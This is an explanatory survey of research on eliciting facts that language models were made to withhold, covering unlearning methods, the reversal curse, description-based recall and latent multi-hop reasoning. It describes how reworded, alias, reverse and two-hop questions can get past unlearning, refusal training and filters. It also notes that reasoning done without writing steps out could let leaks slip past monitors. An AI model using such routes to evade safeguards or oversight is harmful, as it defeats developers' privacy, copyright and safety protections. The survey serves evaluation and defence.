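# Indirect elicitation of withheld information from language models through paraphrased and descriptive questions

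## What does it mean to withhold a fact, and what counts as an indirect question?

Large language models learn facts about people, books and events as they are trained to predict text. Developers sometimes want a model to withhold some of those facts. They may try to remove the facts, train the model to decline, or instruct it not to reveal them. The obvious way to check whether this worked is to ask for the fact directly. Indirect elicitation means asking another way, by rewording the request, describing a person without naming them, or using related facts to get to the answer. A model that passes the direct check may still reveal the fact when asked indirectly.

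One reason to withhold facts is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. Another reason is copyright. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reproduces text from the Harry Potter novels. A third reason is that some knowledge is dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, written partly to measure whether an attempt to remove such knowledge has worked.

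The reason for withholding information determines what a developer has to hide. Bogen and colleagues point out that copyright protects a novel's wording and not the facts in it. A publisher's copyright complaint is therefore no reason to hide who wrote the book. A privacy request may concern one sentence about one person. Worries about weapons concern a whole field of know-how, so there is no list of names to remove.

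### One fact, six questions

Suppose a developer wants a model to withhold facts about the novelist Stephen King. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses him as its worked example, and one of the facts it marks for removal is that his spouse is Tabitha King. Stephen King is the target entity, and the marriage is the withheld fact.

| Type of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
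| Direct | Who is Stephen King's spouse? | Tabitha King |
| Paraphrase | Whom did Stephen King marry? | Tabitha King |
| Alias | Who is Stephen Edwin King's spouse? | Tabitha King |
| Reverse | Which author is Tabitha King's husband? | Stephen King |
| Description | Who is the spouse of the writer nicknamed the King of Horror? | Tabitha King |
| Two-hop | Who is the spouse of the author of *The Shining*? | Tabitha King |

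A filter that scans questions for the string "Stephen King" catches the direct question and the paraphrase. It misses the other four, including the alias, in which a middle name separates "Stephen" from "King".

King is a convenient example but probably not a typical one. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a celebrity, since celebrities appear throughout the training data and are in the public eye anyway. They expect real deletion requests to concern people who are mentioned in only a few documents.

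Reverse questions work as a test only when the fact points back to a single entity. "Who is Tabitha King's husband?" has one right answer, but "Who lives in Maine?" has more than a million. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark built from databases of facts, therefore scores reverse questions strictly only for facts from Wikidata, not for looser associations such as what an object is good for. Most Wikidata relations have one answer, since a capital, for example, belongs to one country.

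The description question and the two-hop question overlap, and studies draw the line in different places, so two studies that both report "multi-hop" leakage may not have measured the same thing. "The author of *The Shining*" is a description, but the model needs a second fact, who wrote the book, to resolve it. "The King of Horror" works more like a nickname, and Shah and colleagues count it as a single step. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, put both in one class of "indirect" questions. To ask when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, they ask how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. Dahal and colleagues give "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" as a multi-hop question, where the withheld fact is that Einstein won the prize. This is arguably a reverse question with a description attached,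 since it includes the prize and the answer is the man.

### Triples and bridge entities

The usual notation for a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object: (Stephen King, spouse, Tabitha King). Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, say that a model possesses a fact if it can produce the right object from the subject and the relation. Triples chain when the object of one is the subject of the next. The two-hop question about King's marriage runs like this:

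(*The Shining*, author, Stephen King) → (Stephen King, spouse, Tabitha King)

Stephen King is the bridge entity because he is in the middle of the chain but is not named in the question. Adding (Jack Torrance, protagonist of, *The Shining*) to the start of the chain produces the three-hop question "Who is the spouse of the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?"

There are many of these routes. Shah and colleagues map them by asking the unmodified model about a person, breaking its answer into triples, and repeating the procedure for each new name that appears. For the average person in one of their test sets, the map contained about 58 entities at a depth of one step and about 140 at three, even though the search narrowed at every step. A developer cannot cut all the links, because the model needs to keep many of them. For example, Shah and colleagues treat Jack Torrance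 being the protagonist of *The Shining* as a fact the model should keep, even when King is the target.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort indirect questions into six logical forms, of which the chain and the alias are the most familiar. The other four require applying a general rule to a particular case, finding what meets several conditions at once (which author lives in Maine and wrote *The Shining*?), ruling out every candidate but one, or working backwards from a consequence that does not hold. By their count, earlier multi-hop benchmarks covered only one form, mainly chains.

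### Is the name the answer or the bridge?

Studies often mix two cases that are worth separating. The answer to "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" is the entity's name, so the model leaks something only if it writes "Stephen King." The bridge, meaning the unnamed entity that connects the question to the answer, is *The Shining*. In "Where was the author of *The Shining* born?" the bridge is King himself, so the model can reveal a fact about him without his name appearing in either the question or the answer.

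In theory, the first case, where the withheld name is the answer, should be easier to guard against. Training that makes the words "Stephen King" improbable should work against any question with that answer, and an output filter can search for the name. When King is only the bridge, the answer need not contain his name, so both safeguards can miss it. But Shah and colleagues tested the first case and found that multi-hop questions often elicited the name after unlearning. In the standard example from Choi and colleagues, which belongs to the second case, Elon Musk asks for the removal of his data, and the test question is where Tesla's CEO was born.

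Some questions fit neither description well. Qian and colleagues withhold the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, then ask on which continent he held citizenship. The question names the target, and the answer, "Europe", does not state the withheld fact. A correct answer shows at most that the model still used the fact to reach it, and with so few continents, a guess will often be right. This seems much weaker evidence of a leak than the answer "Tabitha King". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which multi-hop knowledge a model should lose along with a single fact.

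### Ways of withholding a fact

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that are both now called unlearning: removing the influence of data from a model, and suppressing content in what the model writes. The distinction matters for indirect questions because the right question may still elicit a fact that remains in the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model computes).

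**Leaving data out of training** is the only approach that aims to keep the fact out of the weights from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology with possible weapons uses, using a keyword list and, in some versions, a trained classifier as a second step. They then trained 6.9-billion-weight models on the rest. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, though they could still use it when a prompt supplied it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their training data. The approach looks better suited to a broad topic than to King's marriage, where the developer would have to find every page that mentions the marriage or lets a reader work it out. Even if the developer found them all, the model might still learn of the marriage, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*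 (2026) reports that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data.

**Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the fact from the weights. Bogen and colleagues class most of these methods as suppression, which makes unwanted output less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone. Li and colleagues offered evidence that it is removed. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the internal activity of an unlearned model, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. However, a linear probe can only read information stored in a fairly simple form. More recently, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), summarizing the field in *DETER*, wrote that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas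 filtering the original data gives more lasting protection.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline certain requests but does not remove the withheld fact from the model.

A model trained to keep a secret has to hide something it may also be using. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models with a secret word, a hidden side instruction or an undisclosed belief about the user's gender. A secret learned in training must remain in the model's weights, but the experimenters put the side instruction in the prompt, in encoded form.

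**Instructions and filters** can withhold a fact without changing the model's weights. A developer can add a standing instruction that the user does not see (a system prompt), or run a filter over the questions or the answers. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the information remains somewhere in the system even if the developer has removed it from the model.

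### The main unlearning methods

Unlearning methods start from a forget set, the facts to remove, and usually also from a retain set, the facts that must survive.

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less probable. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon produced gibberish and lost its general abilities.

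Their remedy is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the unwanted answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The factor begins at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and it continues towards zero as the answer becomes less probable, so answers the model has already unlearned eventually stop changing the weights. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO approaches ordinary gradient ascent.

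Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) explains that when DPO is used for unlearning, the better answer is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the worse one is the truth. NPO has no replacement answer, so it is simpler to apply but leaves open what the model will write instead. Peleg and colleagues show that suppression methods, including NPO, can produce gibberish or harmful fabrications. A refusal doesn't prove that the model has forgotten a fact either, because, as *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) points out, learning a new response template does not eliminate the original knowledge.

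Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set text towards a random direction at one chosen layer, while a second term keeps the representation of other text near its original state. An early version, called CUT, pushed towards the difference between how the model represents a novice and how it represents an expert. *TULIP* (2026) describes the result as reduced accessibility of the knowledge, a weaker claim than erasure.

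### The retrained model as the ideal

These methods use less compute to approximate the result of training a new model from scratch on everything except the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as matching that retrained model, and most of the field does the same. This goal has limits, because a model can sometimes infer facts that were not in its training data.

Retraining a large model just for comparison usually takes too much compute. Maini and colleagues got round this by inventing 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. They trained one copy of an existing model further on all 200, and another copy only on the authors not marked for forgetting. An unlearned model can then be compared with the second copy, which never saw the facts to be forgotten. They also measured how probable the model finds a reworded true answer relative to several false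 ones, which can detect a model that no longer recites the fact but still favours it.

Under this ideal, a model should fail all six questions about King's marriage, because a model that never read about the marriage has nothing to retrieve. A model that fails the direct question but answers the two-hop one falls short of the ideal, whatever its score on direct questions. The ideal also separates forgetting from refusing, since a retrained model might well guess a name rather than refuse. A model that replies "I don't know" may have lost the fact or may only have learned the reply, and Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell which from the answer alone.

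## Can a model recognise an entity from a description alone?

A model with nothing withheld can also fail some of the six questions about Stephen King's marriage. To answer the description question, it has to recognise "the writer nicknamed the King of Horror" as King before it can use what it has learned about him. Language models are often worse at naming someone from a description than at describing someone from a name.

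### The reversal curse

The best-known form of this weakness is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* with invented celebrities, who could not have appeared in GPT-3's earlier training data. They trained the model further on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description in another. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that all kept the same order. They then asked the model new questions in both directions.

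| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

GPT-3 almost always produced the right name from a description when its training text had put the description before the name. When the name had come first, it never produced the right name, and gave it no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better in this second case, and neither did models that were also trained on other facts stated in both orders.

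The second experiment used real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it identified a parent 79% of the time. For each of the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, they then asked GPT-4 to name the parent's child. It succeeded on only 33%, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son.

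They call this second result tentative, partly because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They also worried that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, in which case some of the failures came from withholding rather than poor recall. To check, they tested Llama-1 models that had no such training and found the same imbalance.

These are 2023 results on old models, but the explanation still applies to any model that learns by predicting the next word. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that training on "A is B" reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that, for a simplified one-layer model, training in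 one direction gives the right answer to a reverse question the same score as every other candidate name. They then added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. With these statements, the right answer scored highest in the simplified model, and a real model with a billion weights went from answering almost no reversed questions correctly to answering about half.

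Other fixes also change the training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary next-word training still gave close to 0% on reversed questions. Training a model to restore hidden words raised the score on fictional celebrities to 45% for one model and 86% for another, but the score fell to zero if the hidden words never included the name that the reverse question asks for. Their measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that a model stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If so, a model could learn that Stephen King is the King of Horror without learning to produce "Stephen King" from the nickname.

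### When the curse weakens

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. Berglund and colleagues noted that if the prompt states that A is B, a strong model can easily infer that B is A. Jeon and colleagues describe a much weaker curse in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right.

Whether a model can identify an entity from its description also depends on the format of the question. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on text about invented celebrities. After training on text that put the name before the description, the models almost never produced the name when given the description (at most 3.9% on their measure). When given four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So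 the models had learned a link between the person and the description that they could not use in an open question.

Models trained on description-first text showed the opposite pattern, producing the name from the description in an open question but doing about as well as guessing when choosing from four names. Lin and colleagues think this is because models start recalling from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name, sometimes the wrong one. A list of names is little help to a model that has only learned to go from the description to the name.

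More recent models have the same problem in a milder form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Scores in 2023 were near zero, probably in large part because the facts were different. Those about invented celebrities appeared in only one order, whereas the web describes real people in both.

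### How much does recall depend on the name?

Rewording a question while keeping the name has little effect on how well a model answers it. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between wordings close to the source text and more natural ones, and found no significant effect. An unaltered model should therefore usually be able to answer a paraphrased question.

Changing an entity's name can change whether a model answers correctly. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for the same facts about entities under different names, taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Changes in punctuation or accents rarely affected the result. Aliases and abbreviations changed it much more often, sometimes from wrong to right. For example, one model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one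 for Pepillo II, the same man. An entity's total frequency across all its names also helped predict accuracy, even after accounting for the frequency of the name used. Models therefore seem to share some knowledge between an entity's names, but not all of it.

Removing the name altogether also tends to lower recall. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares plain questions, such as what the capital of Germany is, with short stories in which a traveller arrives in Germany and heads for "the country's political capital". The stories consistently lowered recall across five languages, though less in larger models. This may be partly because of how training text refers to entities. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that, among facts that appear often in training, those a model answered correctly had appeared with explicit names slightly more often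 than those it answered incorrectly.

Models can still identify an entity without being given its name. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contestants hear a clue and identify what it describes. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), five open models, all small enough to run on a personal computer, answered between 58% and 74% of a sample of 1,384 clues. However, quiz writers choose subjects that viewers have a chance of knowing, and many of the clues have long been online, so the models may have seen them in training.

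### ShadowBench: the same question with and without the name

Few studies test how removing a person's name affects a model's accuracy as directly as *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026). Each question gives one trait of an unnamed person and asks which of four other traits belongs to the same person. For example, one question says that "the subject" founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct answer says that the subject is the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The model has to connect both traits to Jeff Bezos, though neither names him. The control version names him in the question and is otherwise identical. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

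The traits come from Wikipedia pages on technology figures, tennis players and actors as of January 1, 2023. Maharjan and Liu scored each person's fame from page views, references and article length, and kept the top and bottom tenths, leaving out people with very short articles. They checked by hand that each description fitted only one person. In a sample of ten people, 2.1% of the original sentences remained after filtering.

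Maharjan and Liu revised the wrong choices twice to remove shortcuts to the answer. In the first version, models could match "she" in the question to a woman among the choices. The second version replaced the pronouns and limited the wrong choices to people within 25 years of the subject, but phrases such as "Best Actress" still gave away the gender. In the final version, the wrong choices describe people of the same gender and level of fame as the subject. The score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on famous actors fell from 57% in the first version to 44% in the last, so part of its early score had come from shortcuts.

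| Group | GPT-5.4, with name | GPT-5.4, without | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with name | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 97.59% | 92.48% | 98.76% | 96.13% |
| Technology, lesser-known | 89.06% | 76.63% | 91.59% | 80.65% |
| Tennis, famous | 93.39% | 87.28% | 93.39% | 88.06% |
| Tennis, lesser-known | 85.08% | 77.96% | 84.78% | 79.05% |
| Actors, famous | 96.82% | 95.36% | 99.14% | 98.54% |
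| Actors, lesser-known | 77.56% | 56.93% | 78.42% | 61.69% |

The largest losses were on lesser-known actors, at 20.63 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's summary gives a drop of over 20% for both models, which is too high for Claude on these figures. Maharjan and Liu also call the name a "mandatory" trigger for recall, which seems too strong because Claude scored 98.54% on famous actors without the name.

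Accuracy scores understate how much worse GPT-5.4 does with a description than with a name, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. It scored 56.93% on questions that described lesser-known actors without naming them. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew the answer to about 43% of these questions, compared with about 70% when it had the name.

A model can show a small gap between its scores with and without names because it has little information about the entities, rather than because it recognises them well from descriptions. Llama 3 8B scored only 33.62% on lesser-known actors when given the name, and less than three points lower without it.

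### Fame and written reasoning

Both larger models lost more on lesser-known people than on famous ones in all three fields. Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a failure of recall rather than a lack of stored knowledge. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% from obscure ones. Without written reasoning, it could reliably recall 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones.

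A model that reasons in writing before answering can recall some facts it would miss if it answered immediately. Written reasoning cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2, and it helped Gemini 3 Pro more on obscure facts than on popular ones.

It is less clear why reasoning should help with a fact that needs no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the gain comes from extra computation alone. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Much of the rest comes from related facts that the model writes down while reasoning, which make the right answer easier to reach. But the model can invent some of those facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts led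 to wrong answers more often.

On ShadowBench, only the two small models can be compared with and without written reasoning, since the larger ones always reasoned in writing. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's scores in all six groups. It raised Llama 3 8B's scores on famous people, by 19 points for actors, but lowered them on lesser-known people in every field. A plausible explanation for the drop is that Llama's reasoning led to the wrong person.

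When the reasoning works, it is often because the model supplies the missing name. On the Blue Origin question, Qwen3-8B wrote that the founder was Jeff Bezos and then looked for the choice that fitted him. Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly with reasoning and told it not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Part of the drop may be due to selection, since a model will rarely repeat a perfect score on questions chosen because it got them right, and part may be because the odd instruction distracted the model. But 63% is still well above chance, so the model often answered correctly without writing the name.

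### Weak recall can look like withholding

When questions described lesser-known actors without naming them, GPT-5.4 got 43% wrong, even with nothing withheld. If a developer made the model unlearn one of those actors and it then failed 43% of such questions about them, that failure rate alone would not be evidence that the unlearning had worked.

Every test needs the unaltered model as a baseline. The tester should ask the altered and unaltered models the same questions, in the same format and with the same setting for written reasoning, because format and written reasoning both change what a model can recall. Only questions that the unaltered model answers correctly can show whether the altered one has lost anything. When testing unlearned models, Maharjan and Liu keep only the questions that the original model solved by identifying the person. One attempt per question is an unreliable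 filter, though, because an unaltered model can answer correctly once and fail the next time. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to every question, which gives a much steadier baseline.

Even with a baseline, a model that fails to write a name may still have recognised the entity. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and found information about the object's name in their internal activity. However, one of the three measures stayed near chance, and later checks weakened the result. Results were mixed on whether the internal activity differs when a model cannot produce the name. The study also concerned common nouns, not people.

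The baseline is hardest to get for obscure people, because unaltered models have the most trouble recognising them from a description. For some of them, the unaltered model may answer so few description questions that almost nothing is left to test. The baseline also matters most for obscure people, if Maini and colleagues are right that most real deletion requests will concern them.

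## Can a model chain two facts without writing the steps down?

To say who is married to the author of *The Shining*, a model has to recall that Stephen King wrote the book and then recall whom he married. If it can write before answering, it can write "Stephen King" and continue from there. If it has to answer at once, it must combine the two facts inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. Latent reasoning matters for withholding because the model can use King's identity without writing his name, so a developer who searches its written reasoning for the name will not find it.

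### Why the order of the layers matters

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. To produce each word or piece of a word, the model runs the text through the stack once, and each layer uses only what the layers below it computed. Earlier research suggests that a network stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why chaining two facts is difficult when a model's layers run in a fixed order. Suppose a model looks up who wrote *The Shining* in layer 10 and King's spouse in layer 20. King's name is then ready in time for the second lookup. If the layers are swapped, the model identifies King only after passing the layer where it could have looked up his spouse. Writing King's name down solves the problem, because the model then takes the name as input and runs through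 every layer again.

The order of the layers is probably not the whole explanation. If facts were stored at random depths, they would be in the right order about half the time, so a model that knew both facts should answer about half of all two-hop questions, or more if it stores some facts in several places. Balesni and colleagues found that models scored far below that on invented facts. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by letting the first fact of each pair change only the lower layers and the second only the layers above them. The model still could not chain the facts, but this training also made it worse at recalling each fact alone, which could partly explain the failure.

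*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the bridge and the answer inside two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions the models got right. Liu and colleagues copied the internal state from each layer into a separate prompt and recorded which entity the model named. On two-hop questions, the bridge first appeared in Llama at about layer 5 on average and the answer at about layer 10, as the layer-order account predicts. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at about layer 4, before the first bridge at about layer 6, which could not happen if the model followed the chain one fact at a time. Liu and colleagues think the model recalls likely answers directly from the wording of the question. Readings from the lowest layers are noisy, but the pattern in Llama remained after they filtered out doubtful readings.

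### Chaining invented facts

Balesni and colleagues wanted a test that a model could pass only by chaining two facts. They invented 693 triplets, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the single facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts and first saw the two-hop question in the test.

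All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they scored at chance. The two open models gave the right city no more probability than a random city from the test. An extra training objective that pushed Llama to represent the bridge at layer 10 did not help either. Llama learned to represent the bridge for the training questions but not for new ones.

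Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions correctly when both facts of a triplet had always appeared in the same training document. It also succeeded without extra training when the prompt stated the facts, mixed with ten unrelated triplets.

In the last experiment, only the first fact in each pair was invented. Llama learned, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already knew who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. It was unlikely to answer a two-hop question without knowing the real fact, so it answered roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts.

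This last experiment is the best evidence that latent chaining happens, because no web page connects an invented woman to the creator of Scala. The same-document result is weaker evidence. Balesni and colleagues suggest that seeing Russ and Showing in one document may let a model link the two directly, without going through Hay.

### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A correct answer about real facts does not prove that the model chained them, because its training text may already contain the two-hop answer. A magazine profile could mention *The Shining* and Tabitha King in the same paragraph, and the model could learn to associate them without using the fact that she is married to Stephen King. The wording can also make the answer easy to guess. When asked for the official language of the country where someone with an Italian surname was born, a model can guess "Italian" and will often be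 right.

Researchers who want to measure reasoning have to exclude both memorised answers and lucky guesses. Someone testing for leaks mainly has to exclude the guesses, which reveal nothing. If a model has memorised that the author of *The Shining* is married to Tabitha King, its answer still reveals the withheld fact, even though it did no chaining.

Removing questions that models can answer through shortcuts can greatly change the results. In 2024, on questions screened for shortcuts, the best models chained two facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge between them was a country, but about 5% of the time when it was a year. This difference may arise because text often discusses a country along with its capital, language and leader, whereas fewer facts are firmly tied to a year.

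In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts and dropped any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities. They counted a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. With written reasoning off, the large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions. With four or more hops, none answered more than 12% correctly.

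Unscreened questions can make a much smaller model look better than this. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a common set of multi-hop questions. The model knew all the single facts behind 672 of the four-hop questions, and the paper's counts imply that it answered 41% of those correctly. An 8-billion-weight model from 2024 is unlikely to chain four facts more than three times as reliably as the large models of 2026. A likely reason for its higher score is that many MQuAKE questions have a shortcut, though the two question sets differ in other ways too. Shortcuts would also explain why the answer to a four-hop question can appear inside Llama before the first bridge.

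### How well do recent models do?

One set of questions from January 2026 makes shortcuts unlikely by connecting facts that few people would put together. For example, one question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%. The models had to reply with the answer alone.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
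|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance at four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are unrelated to the question, but they give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, repeating "Let me think." had a similar but smaller effect on single facts.

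The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. To limit this, the test supplied the start of Gemini's reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. If Gemini sometimes reasoned and the service did not return that reasoning, the scores are too high. The problem is probably small, because replies were limited to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for reasoning, and a model writing out its steps in hidden reasoning should have done better at four hops.

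OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. One question starts from Belgrade, whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts without writing out any reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When Belgrade was described only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra was still right in 70% of 50 attempts and Sol was never right. These results come from an informal test of 24 handwritten questions, so they show that Astra can do this but not how often it would succeed on a broader set.

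The improvement extends beyond trivia. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. They measured each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. The task length frontier models can handle at that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. Some of the benchmarks also test plain recall, so the trend doesn't measure reasoning alone.

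A follow-up estimate for Astra is about 15 to 40 minutes, far above the earlier trend. But Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to measure its limit. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that Astra would fail completely on ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks.

### Small models and facts in the prompt

Small models can fail at two hops even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

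Almost every model scored close to that. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers (the standard design for language models) did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models were right at least 99% of the time when a short prompt gave the person's birth year directly, so the difficulty was in the second hop.

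At least one 8-billion-weight model, Llama 3 8B, chained facts stated in the prompt in experiments by Balesni and colleagues. It had been trained to follow instructions and had learned from far more text than the models Allen-Zhu tested, which had only finished their first stage of training. The birth-year test does not measure whether a model can chain well-known facts from memory.

Large models can easily chain two facts when the prompt states them plainly. Detkov and colleagues gave the entities in their Wikidata chains invented names, so that the models could not answer from memory, and listed the facts among 16 decoy chains. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. The same models did poorly when the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. They could nearly always name a neighbour of a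 given point, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. That task is harder than following a chain because the model must also rule out closer points.

As models get better at latent reasoning, withheld facts should become easier to elicit indirectly. Suppose a developer withholds King's marriage by suppressing the direct answer but leaving the fact in the weights. A weak model may fail the two-hop question because it cannot chain the two facts. A stronger model with the same protection may answer it, so a method that passed on the old model needs to be retested on the new one. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved withheld information, and a stronger model might also be better at recognising what it should not reveal.

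Better latent reasoning would matter most for models that answer immediately, because models that write out their steps can already chain facts reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the January 2026 questions right when it could reason in writing. With better latent reasoning, more leaks could happen without the model writing down the bridge fact, which a monitor might have caught.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning are harder to chain

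Many experiments on withholding use facts that researchers implanted by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. These facts seem harder to chain than facts the model learned in its original training, or pretraining.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that chaining can fail because the form in which a model learns to output a name may not match the form it needs as input. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up where Hay was born, it needs the form that the name takes inside the network when the model reads it. Written reasoning removes the problem because the model writes the name and then reads it back.

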